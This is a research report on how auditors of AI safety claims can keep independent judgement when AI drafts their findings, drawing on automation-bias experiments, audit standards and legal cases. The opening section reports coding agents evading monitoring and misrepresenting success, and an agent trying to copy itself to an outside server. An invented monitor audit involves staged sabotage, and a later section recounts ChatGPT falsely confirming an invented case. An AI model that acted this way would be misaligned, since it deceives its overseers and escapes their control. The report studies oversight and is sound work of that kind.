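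How useful these rates are depends on how common the behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent, and of misrepresenting success in about another 2 percent. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain such behaviour, and a model that detects it at the sandbagging rates. The model flags 160 of the 200 and 490 harmless transcripts, so about a quarter of its alarms are real.

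An auditor who reads the 650 flagged transcripts could find up to 160 bad ones, but she could expect to find only 13 in 650 transcripts chosen at random. The model therefore helps a lot with collecting examples of what agents do wrong, even though it raises false alarms and misses 40 cases.

Hall and Thompson think such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Their first judgement needs some qualification for rare behaviours. In this example, the auditor can correct the raw share of alarms, 6.5 percent, by subtracting the expected false alarms and allowing for missed cases, which gives the right answer of 2 percent. But if the model's false-alarm rate on her transcripts were 6 percent and she assumed 5, the same correction would give 3.3 percent. Her random sample of 650 would give an estimate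 accurate to about one percentage point either way, regardless of the model's error rates. The model's estimate is more useful for common behaviours, or for comparing two sets of similar transcripts, where a wrong false-alarm rate would affect both about equally.

A developer's claim that its agents never did something is much harder to audit this way. If one transcript in the 10,000 showed an agent trying to copy itself to an outside server, a model with these rates would have a one in five chance of missing it. If the model did flag it, the auditor would have to recognise it among about 500 false alarms.

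## Which ways of working help reviewers keep their own judgement?

Training reviewers to be careful, the simplest remedy, leaves much of the problem in place. In the trial with doctors who had taken a course on AI, flawed advice still lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

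Other remedies change the procedure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that make people weigh the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies for overreliance are meant for choosing between right and wrong options, and far fewer for writing. None of the experiments below tested safety auditors.

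### Recording a view before seeing the draft

In judgement-first review, the reviewer reads the evidence and records a verdict with reasons before opening the AI's draft. This should weaken anchoring, and it lets the reviewer choose which files to open without the draft's influence.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues called these three hurdles "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for interruptions that make people stop and think.

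When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who faced a hurdle. The hurdles also reduced how often people followed the wrong suggestion, from 64 to 48 percent. But people without AI found the right ingredient in 49 percent of the same meals, so the hurdles recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

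Answering first did not work measurably better than waiting or clicking, but the experiment had only about 45 people per design and could have missed a moderate difference. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with the hurdles (57 percent) as without them (56 percent), so people probably also rejected some good suggestions.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people made numerical estimates, and only the order varied: they saw an anchor either before or after some background information. Their estimates were about half of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and about two thirds of the way when it came afterwards. Reading the evidence first therefore seems to reduce an anchor's influence but not eliminate it.

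A trial with doctors is less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after recording their own. As mentioned earlier, both groups did better than doctors without AI. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, which is not a significant difference. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

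This is weak evidence against judgement-first review. The model alone scored almost 90 percent and doctors scored 75 percent without it, so agreeing with the model usually helped. The researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial can't show which order is better when the model is wrong.

The main drawback of judgement-first review is the extra reading time. The doctors had to read a short case whichever opinion came first, but an auditor has to read a whole folder that the draft was supposed to summarise.

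The procedure can also become a formality if reviewers get their "own" view from a chatbot. ICML, a large machine learning conference, banned some of its 2026 peer reviewers from using language models. In an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. The conference hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert telltale phrases, but this flagged only about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. Reviewers often broke the ban because they had heavy workloads or were unsure what counted as forbidden use. An audit body can at least hold back its own AI draft until the reviewer has submitted a first view.

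### One finding from start to finish

In another version of the invented audit, the developer still claims that its monitor would catch sabotage. A coordinator gives the auditor this claim and the folder but withholds the draft.

| Step | What the auditor does | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads only the claim | The evidence she would need: detection rate, hours of operation, response to alerts |
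| 2 | Opens every file | 41 of 50 attempts flagged, staff response within a day, monitor off for nine days, with the file and line for each |
| 3 | Reaches a verdict | "Partly supported", 70 percent sure; would reconsider if another monitor had covered the nine days |
| 4 | Submits this record, then receives the draft | Every difference: the draft has 47 flagged attempts, no mention of the nine days and the verdict "supported", but it notes that the test used an older version of the monitor |
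| 5 | Settles each difference from the evidence | Which account was right, and the passage that proves it |
| 6 | Signs the finding | Her final verdict, and what changed since step 3 and why |

She checks each kind of disagreement differently. Because the two figures differ, she recounts the flagged attempts in the raw results and gets 41 again. The draft was wrong, so she also rechecks every other figure that the model took from that file. The nine days appear only in her account, and the older version only in the draft, so she looks for both in the folder. She had overlooked that the developer tested an older version, but the first page of the test report confirms it. She lowers her verdict on the current monitor to "not supported".

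The draft's verdict is still "supported", so a colleague who has seen neither the draft nor the reviewer's text reads the evidence and gives a third opinion. If the colleague and the reviewer disagree, the audit reports both views.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for checking AI judgements in science: work out the answer independently, recompute quantities from the inputs, then use quoted evidence to find where the accounts differ. In the invented case, both accounts were incomplete. An auditor could easily have missed the nine days by starting from the draft, but would have missed the older version if they had never seen it.

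The record also makes it easier to notice when the procedure has become a formality. A first view that reads "evidence looks adequate" and names no files suggests that the reviewer read little. Another warning sign would be a reviewer who regularly disagreed with the drafts at step 3 but always adopted their verdicts by step 6.

### Prompts and delays

A less demanding option is to show the draft immediately but make the reviewer wait or answer a question before accepting it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a language model's answer.

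Ghosh and colleagues tried such prompts on longer material. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft of up to about 650 words. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, while a control group just clicked "Proceed".

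The people who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but only the difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant, not the difference from the control group. In an adjusted analysis, however, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. That analysis also reverses the raw result on which tasks were harder, so the codes for right and wrong answers may be swapped. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt. As published, the experiment is weak evidence that either prompt helps.

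Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although it had the worst raw results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, too, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An audit firm that lets staff choose their favourite prompt may therefore get an ineffective one.

Prompts take little time, and Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental workload. But a reviewer who answers the same question for the fiftieth time may paste in a stock answer. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour, which is too short to show whether the effect wears off. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for friction at critical decision points. In an audit, that could mean using prompts only for the most important findings.

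### Explanations, confidence displays and source links

Asking the AI to explain itself takes almost no extra work, but as mentioned earlier, explanations can fail to reduce overreliance or even increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reaches the same conclusion. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people given immediate explanations did very badly when the AI was wrong. However, everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also got explanations, so the suggestions alone may have caused the harm.

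Telling reviewers how confident the AI is has had mixed results. In the same experiment, showing some participants a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain made no measurable difference. In other research, wording such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on the AI, and Atlassian's "early draft" label made readers more willing to criticise. Reviewers might stop paying attention to such wording or labels if every draft carried the same warning. An auditor also can't learn from a confidence figure which file the model overlooked.

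*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, so linking each claim to its source should help more. The model attaches the exact source passage to each sentence, and the reviewer opens it to check that it supports the claim. Reviewers may still treat the mere presence of a link as support.

Making an AI's work easier to check doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

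Links also don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. An audit team could add a list of every file in the folder, showing where the draft cites each one. In the invented audit, the list would have shown no citations for the incident notes, giving the auditor a reason to open them. This is only a suggestion, but the list would take little work to produce.

### The human writes first and the model criticises

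An audit team can also reverse the usual order by having a person write the finding and a model criticise it. The largest test took place at ICLR, another machine learning conference. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 peer reviews for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks.

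Reviewers who received AI feedback mostly changed their wording. In that group, 26.6 percent revised their text, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. Only slightly more changed a score before the authors replied (8.1 percent compared with 7.5 percent). Neither the average change in scores nor the papers' acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

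*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers. One described the revisions as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit their reviews, perhaps because the reviews needed less work or the reviewers were more set in their views.

This shows that people can accept editorial help without changing their conclusions. It doesn't show that their judgement would withstand a challenge, because the system had no access to their scores and wasn't designed to suggest new ideas. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model gave its own diagnosis and criticised the doctor's, and some doctors did change their conclusions. Among doctors who had answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of nearly 150 cases and fell in 12. So an AI critic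 can improve a reviewer's conclusions, but it will also make some worse.

The ICML experiment fits this pattern. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the papers. Their average scores were almost the same as those of reviewers banned from using the models (3.32 and 3.31 on a six-point scale), although many people in both groups broke the rules. By contrast, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) linked AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 to higher scores and acceptance rates. That conference had no post-review feedback system, so some reviewers may have consulted a model before forming a view.

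The AI critic can also be influenced by the reviewer's answers. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it was given them, compared with 3 percent when it was not. The study used GPT-4, an old model, and newer ones may be less easily influenced. An audit team can avoid the problem by giving the model only the evidence, saving its answer, and then showing it the reviewer's text.

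Writing the finding first takes about as much work as an unaided audit, plus time to deal with the AI's criticism. The ICLR system cost about 50 cents per review. The critique becomes a formality if reviewers accept every suggestion just to finish. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, favour this order but acknowledge that reviewers may accept suggestions uncritically. They propose that reviewers practise on draft reviews containing deliberate flaws.

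### A second reader who has not seen the draft

A second human reader gets the claim and the folder, but not the draft or the first reviewer's verdict. If each reader finds 40 percent of the facts that the draft leaves out, and they miss facts independently, together they will find 64 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because both readers often miss the same hard-to-notice facts.

Kim and colleagues cite a peer review experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Human readers also often disagree when no AI is involved. Thakkar and colleagues mention a 2014 test in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. A second reader's disagreement therefore doesn't prove the draft wrong, and the team has to go back to the evidence.

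This procedure takes the most work because it requires another full reading. It becomes a formality if the second reader hears the first verdict before reaching their own, or if the coordinator sends them only the files that the draft cites.

A much cheaper option is to add a second model from another developer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested models on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, some of them deleted clauses. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a good reason to use more than one. But the benchmark did not measure false alarms, and some types of error might escape all the models. Models are also poor at noticing omissions, so a result of "no problems found" should not replace a human reading. The second model should be given the evidence before the first model's draft, so that it doesn't simply follow the draft.

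### Seeded errors during live work

To use seeded errors in a real audit, a coordinator outside the review team plants them in findings that people have already verified, then mixes those findings with the real drafts. Reviewers know that errors are planted but not where. After the reviewers sign, the coordinator removes the planted errors, records who found them, and tells the reviewers.

Planting errors is mainly a way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, but it could also help them catch more. It makes mistakes less rare, and people search better when there is more to find. It also allows immediate feedback, which helped people solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles when combined with payment. Whether the same would happen in an audit is unknown. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers at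 AI companies, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by seeding analyses with errors, such as an unsuitable statistical test or leakage between training and test data. Safety researchers already produce staged attacks that could be used to test people who check agents' actions. Repeating the test would show whether reviewers are losing skill, but only at catching the types of error that somebody thought to plant.

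Seeding drafts with deliberate errors takes time, both to prepare the errors and to review them, and an error could end up in a published audit. Seeding does little to keep reviewers alert if the errors are obvious, or if every batch contains exactly one and reviewers stop looking once they find it.

### How strong is the evidence?

The ranking below reflects how well experiments support the claim that a procedure reduces errors in the final text.

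| Rank | Procedure | Best evidence | Tested on long documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Prompts and delays | More correct answers when the AI was wrong; unclear results on drafts | No: short decisions, and drafts of up to about 650 words |
| 1= | Judgement-first review | One of the three hurdles in the same experiment; weaker anchoring; no advantage in the doctors' trial | No: short decisions only |
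| 3 | Human writes, model criticises | Better diagnoses than without AI; clearer peer reviews | Yes for wording; short cases only for conclusions |
| 4 | Second model from another developer | Different models catch different planted errors | Yes, but without human reviewers |
| 5 | Seeded errors | Indirect: feedback and more frequent errors help people | No test during live audits |
| 6 | Second human reader | Indirect: people read and judge differently | Peer review only, without AI drafts |
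| 7 | Source links | Indirect: people defer more when checking is hard | No direct test |
| 8 | Explanations and confidence displays | Often no benefit, sometimes harm | No: mostly short decisions |

An audit body shouldn't choose a way of working by its rank alone. A prompt can make an auditor think harder about the draft, but it doesn't make her read the incident notes. If omissions are the main worry, judgement-first review or a second human reader makes more sense despite the extra work, because someone then has to read the source material without the draft as a guide.

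## What do existing audit rules say about checking and unaided work?

Financial auditors judge whether a company's accounts are accurate, often after somebody else has examined the same records. They had rules about relying on other people's work long before AI could draft anything. The most relevant are the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and adopted by many countries, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standards for audits of US-listed companies. These rules don't bind AI safety auditors, but they deal with a similar problem.

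### Work by the company's own auditors

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls and records. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) requires an external auditor who wants to use that work to first assess whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic. If they fail on any of these, the external auditor must not use their work. Being strong in either competence or objectivity can't make up for lacking the other.

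By analogy, a developer's own model would struggle to pass this test when it analyses that developer's agents. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol could read far more than the investigators, but it tended to accept the agents' point of view. An auditor following the logic of ISA 610 would have had to ask whether the model was objective enough to use at all, however capable it was.

The external auditor must also make all the significant judgements, such as how high the risks are and whether the tests were sufficient. In the standard's example, internal auditors working under the external auditor's supervision may check how long each unpaid bill has been overdue, but the external auditor has to decide whether the company has set aside enough money for customers who will never pay. Similarly, in the invented audit of a monitor, a model could count how many staged attacks the monitor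 flagged, while the auditor would decide whether 50 attacks were enough to support the developer's claim.

The more judgement a task needs, and the higher the risk, the more of the work the external auditor has to do directly. The auditor must also consider whether they are still involved enough to give an opinion, given all the work they have used from others.

Another rule, on reviewing one's own work, bars internal auditors from helping the external auditor with anything that they have already worked on and that their department reports to management. If safety auditors applied the same rule to models, a model that had helped write a risk report could not help audit it.

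### How reperformance works

An external auditor who uses internal auditors' work must read their reports, test whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and reperform some of the work. The external auditor must also document how they assessed the internal auditors, which work they used and why, and how they checked it.

Suppose internal auditors examined 200 expense claims and concluded that all had valid receipts. The external auditor might check the receipts for 20 of those claims to see whether they support the same conclusion. If the original items are no longer available, the auditor can examine similar ones. The IAASB considers this kind of reperformance more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors or reading their working papers. The external auditor doesn't have to reperform work in every area, but should concentrate on areas that involve more judgement and higher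 risk.

The standard specifies only "some", although the exact number matters a great deal. If the internal auditors had wrongly approved 10 of the 200 claims, checking a random sample of 20 would catch at least one of those errors about two times in three. If they had wrongly approved only two, the chance would be about one in five. Both figures assume that the external auditor recognises any bad receipt in the sample.

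Reperformance also differs from unaided work. The auditor carries out the procedure independently but may already know the first result, because the standard requires them to read the internal auditors' reports and doesn't require them to reperform the work first. An auditor who knows that a colleague accepted all 200 receipts might accept a doubtful one more easily. The standard also doesn't specify whether an auditor may use AI to reperform the work.

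Reperformance can also miss omissions, depending on which material the auditor selects. To find cases like the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, an auditor would have to sample material the model had not flagged.

### Specialists, company data and software

The US rules on internal auditors are similar. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2605, as quoted by the IIA (the internal auditors' professional body), the external auditor should assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity. The external auditor must also test some of their work, using either the same items they examined or similar ones.

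The United States once came closer to setting a minimum for the work auditors must do themselves. A 2004 PCAOB standard on companies' internal controls required the auditor's own work to provide the "principal evidence" for the opinion. After complaints about cost, the board replaced it in 2007 with *Auditing Standard 5*, which dropped this requirement and tied the amount of personal work to risk. Even the older rule only limited how much auditors could rely on other people's work, and did not specify how they had to reach their own conclusions.

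The rules on using specialists are less demanding in one respect, because they don't require the auditor to redo the specialist's work, which would often be impossible. Under ISA 620, an auditor who can't value a mine or a pension fund may use an expert's valuation after assessing the expert's competence and objectivity. The auditor must then consider whether the expert's findings, assumptions, methods and source data are reasonable.

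A safety auditor's AI tool could resemble either an internal auditor or a specialist. The rules for internal auditors seem the better guide when the tool summarises logs that the auditor could have read with more time, because the auditor can redo a sample. The rules for specialists fit better when the tool analyses something the auditor can't follow, but they judge competence partly by qualifications and a professional record, which a newly released model doesn't have.

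A newer US rule covers information that a company receives from outsiders, such as a customer's order, and passes to its auditors in electronic form. Under an amendment described in a PCAOB release (2025), auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. The rule applies to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB adopted the wider set of changes to reduce the chance that auditors who use technology-assisted analysis sign a report without enough evidence. The equivalent for safety auditors would be to check that a folder of logs is complete before asking a model to summarise it.

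*Technology Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance for auditors from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), warns that technology can cause automation bias. It also suggests that technology may reduce confirmation bias, groupthink and overconfidence, because software has no existing beliefs and no wish to conform. That reasoning fits a program that adds up invoices, but language models can behave as if they had existing beliefs and a wish to conform. In the trial with doctors described earlier, GPT-4 was far more likely to list all of a doctor's diagnoses after being shown them.

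Other professional bodies give similar warnings. The AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, recommends training staff to avoid automation bias (*Impact of AI on Auditors*). CalCPA, California's society of accountants, says an AI-generated exception report is not sufficient audit evidence on its own.

### British guidance on AI in audits

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), goes into much more detail in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026). The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance lists omissions alongside invented facts, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies as the main ways a language model's output can go wrong. Under the guidance, reviewers should check that an output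 is complete as well as accurate, and be aware of automation bias.

The guidance says a review "may involve forming an independent view" to compare with the AI's output. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI-written list of risks might also think of possible risks themselves. That is close to unaided work, but the guidance leaves the extent of review to professional judgement. If a tool has done well in tests and staff know how to use it, a firm may decide that less review is needed.

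Two worked examples show how widely that judgement can vary. In the first, a fictional audit firm uses AI to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes too, and to look more closely at anything that is surprising or affects the risk assessment. It considered building a more complex tool that might have removed the need to read them, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

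This is a strong safeguard against omissions, because somebody reads the whole source. It might not prevent anchoring, since the example doesn't say whether the auditor reads the minutes before or after the summary. The tool is meant to help auditors focus on the most relevant passages, which suggests they see the summary first. The tool may also save them little time.

In the second example, the same firm uses AI to score a client's contracts for the risk that the client has recorded revenue wrongly. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody has to check each score, but the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the client. The tool can also refer difficult cases to a person. So the model largely determines what the auditor reads, as it did when Anthropic searched its contractors' chats.

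The firm relies instead on testing the tool before anyone uses it. The tests include contracts from different industries, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and the firm treats the results as a good guide to how the tool will perform on real audits. That may be reasonable for revenue contracts, which share many features. Safety auditors would have more trouble, because the next developer's agents may misbehave in ways no test included. The firm's auditors are also supposed to watch for signs that the low-scoring contracts are riskier than expected, but they would have to notice them while reading other contracts.

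The FRC defends this kind of trade-off, saying a firm may accept a greater chance of faulty AI output if the audit as a whole is still more likely to find a serious misstatement than it would be with other methods. This is the same reasoning as judging AI use by the errors that remain in the published audit, and it needs the same figures. The guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate or require firms to measure how well auditors do without the tool. It does mention that teams trying out a tool before full approval often carry out the usual procedures in parallel, when they could collect such figures.

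The web version of the guidance opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result. Readers are told which version to trust and can decide how much to check.

### Rules still in progress

International rules on AI in audits are at an earlier stage. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants named supervising and reviewing work done with AI tools as a practical challenge. According to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the board published the first of four guides, which explains basic concepts and responsibilities, in November 2026. The guide on oversight during an audit is due in April or May 2027. None of the guides will add requirements.

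The board is also revising its standards on evidence, including ISA 500, partly because auditors and their clients use more technology. Comments on IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026) are due by 15 December, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for late 2027. In the United States, the accountants' institute AICPA published its own practice aid in October. According to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026), one part covers AI in a company's financial reporting and the other the auditor's own tools.

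### AI law and evaluators' terms

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

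This is a weak protection for independent judgement. The law requires builders to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, and organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people. But an overseer can be aware of the bias and still be affected by it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum work. However, both may see the system's answer before making their own judgement.

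High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2028. A tool that summarises logs for a safety auditor isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it even then.

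The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant to safety audits. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to use qualified, independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code also covers how rigorous the tests should be and what access evaluators need. It doesn't say how much of their analysis evaluators may have a model write, or require them to disclose that they used one.

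California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, and it doesn't address how evaluators use AI.

The terms that developers and evaluators have made public deal mostly with money, access and publication. Anthropic, for example, bars evaluators from holding equity and had a veto over METR's February review. METR and Redwood described at length how they used AI in the Hugging Face investigation, but other evaluators could say much less.

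### Lawyers who sign AI-written text

Courts have taken a simpler approach and hold a lawyer who signs a document responsible for its contents. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In the first, a claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five invented judgments. In the second, 18 of the 45 judgments cited were invented, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research.

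The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. They have the same duty when somebody else did the research, just as they would with a trainee's work. The barrister denied using AI to write her document. The court did not believe her explanation, but it could conclude that she had failed in her duty without establishing which tool had produced the citations.

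In the best-known American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by ChatGPT's invented cases after others had questioned them. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said it was. An auditor who asks a model to confirm the model's own finding makes a similar mistake.

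Safety auditors could adopt the principle easily, but enforcing it would be harder. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and an opposing lawyer has good reason to look. The council's lawyers discovered the problem in *Ayinde* this way. A safety audit often has no opposing side, and outsiders may not be allowed to see the evidence.

Invented citations are also errors of commission. Lawyers have a separate duty to tell the court about important rulings that go against their client, which addresses one kind of omission. To meet it, they have to look for cases the draft doesn't mention. Similarly, a safety auditor would search the folder for evidence against the draft's verdict.

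### Does any rule set a minimum?

The table separates the reviewer's independence from the client, the quality of the evidence, and the reviewer's own reasoning. People often call all three independence or rigour.

| Rule | What it mainly governs | Minimum of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 610 on internal auditors | Quality of evidence, including the internal auditors' objectivity; own reasoning, because the auditor makes the significant judgements | None: "some" reperformance, possibly after seeing the first result |
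| ISA 620 on specialists | Quality of evidence | None |
| AS 2605 on internal auditors | Quality of evidence | None: tests of some of the work |
| PCAOB amendment on electronic information | Quality of evidence | None |
| FRC guidance | Quality of evidence; own reasoning, through warnings about automation bias and the option of an independent view | None: left to professional judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Own reasoning, through awareness of automation bias | None: two human checkers for some biometric matches |
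| EU code of practice | Independence from the developer; quality of evidence | None |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of evaluators' involvement | None |
| *Ayinde v Haringey* | Quality of evidence, through a duty to check sources | None: every citation needs checking, in any order |

None of these rules requires a reviewer to reach a conclusion on any part of the evidence before seeing AI output. Stricter rules may exist elsewhere, because other countries and US states have their own laws, audit firms rarely publish their internal manuals, and most contracts between developers and evaluators are private.

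A rule requiring unaided work is probably most likely to appear in a firm's manual. The strictest reading requirement in the FRC's guidance, that auditors read the board minutes themselves, comes from the method of a fictional firm used as an example. The FRC presents it as one possible approach, and another firm could decide that its summaries are good enough for auditors to skip the minutes.

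## How much unaided work should a safety audit require?

Existing audit rules set no minimum for unaided work, so anyone writing a standard for AI safety audits would have to choose one. The standard could make auditors redo every conclusion without seeing the AI's draft, redo a random sample, or redo only the conclusions that could change the verdict. It could also set no minimum and instead require a measured rate of catching errors, or ask only that auditors disclose how they used AI.

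*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 71 auditors looked for failures in generative AI, with and without AI assistance. With assistance, the share of their attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But when AI tools assessed the results and drafted the report, auditors often accepted the output with little change. They may have been right to, because accepting a correct draft isn't overreliance. Still, if a standard can require only a few hours of unaided work, auditors should probably spend them judging evidence rather than thinking up attacks.

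### Five possible rules

The best argument for redoing everything is that two people working separately make fewer errors than one person checking another's work. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues on data from 30 medical trials. When two reviewers each extracted the data, the total error rate was lower than when one extracted it and the other verified it (a difference of 21.7 percent), but the work took 49 minutes longer on average. The extra accuracy hardly changed the pooled results of the six meta-analyses. Errors may matter more in a safety audit, since one overlooked test failure can overturn a verdict. Nobody seems to have proposed in print that reviewers redo everything in AI safety audits, and doing so would remove most of the reason for having a draft.

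Redoing a random sample of the work unaided takes far less time than redoing all of it, and shows roughly how many of the findings are wrong. *Randomly auditing research labs* uses a simulation to argue that random audits could be an affordable way to improve science, but nobody seems to have made the same argument for unaided work in AI safety audits. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) is a good model for the procedure. Three reviewers checked 400 items drawn at random from 6,913. They judged each item separately, without seeing the reference answers, the models' judgements or each other's answers, then settled disagreements by consulting the text. However, redoing a sample corrects only the errors in that sample.

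Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues for unaided work on the most important findings, though he is writing about nuclear safety reviews. When an AI-generated conclusion could directly affect the judgement of a safety case, he wants a qualified person to make a first assessment without having seen it. He says this "should not be universal across all AI-assisted activities", because it is justified only where an undetected error would do enough harm. He cites an experiment in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

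The weakness of Stein's rule is that somebody has to decide which findings are important, and if they decide by reading the draft, they will tend to choose the ones it emphasises. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) suggests having people check the claims on which AI tools disagree or reach no clear result. This depends less on the draft's emphasis, but a claim that every tool misreads in the same way "will look clean".

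In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) makes the best case for measuring results instead of prescribing a procedure. He studied New York's court rules, which tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully but not how much checking is enough. In one American case, a lawyer filed documents containing AI hallucinations even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification. A quota of unaided work could fail in the same way if auditors completed it without real attention.

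Williams wants shared measurements of how often AI tools fail and how easily people notice. Stein and Naito (2026, in *Flow-by-Flow*) recommend blind tests to track whether reviewers still find planted errors. None of them proposes replacing unaided work in safety audits with a required catch rate, and nobody else seems to have done so. Measuring that rate well would take many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 30, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

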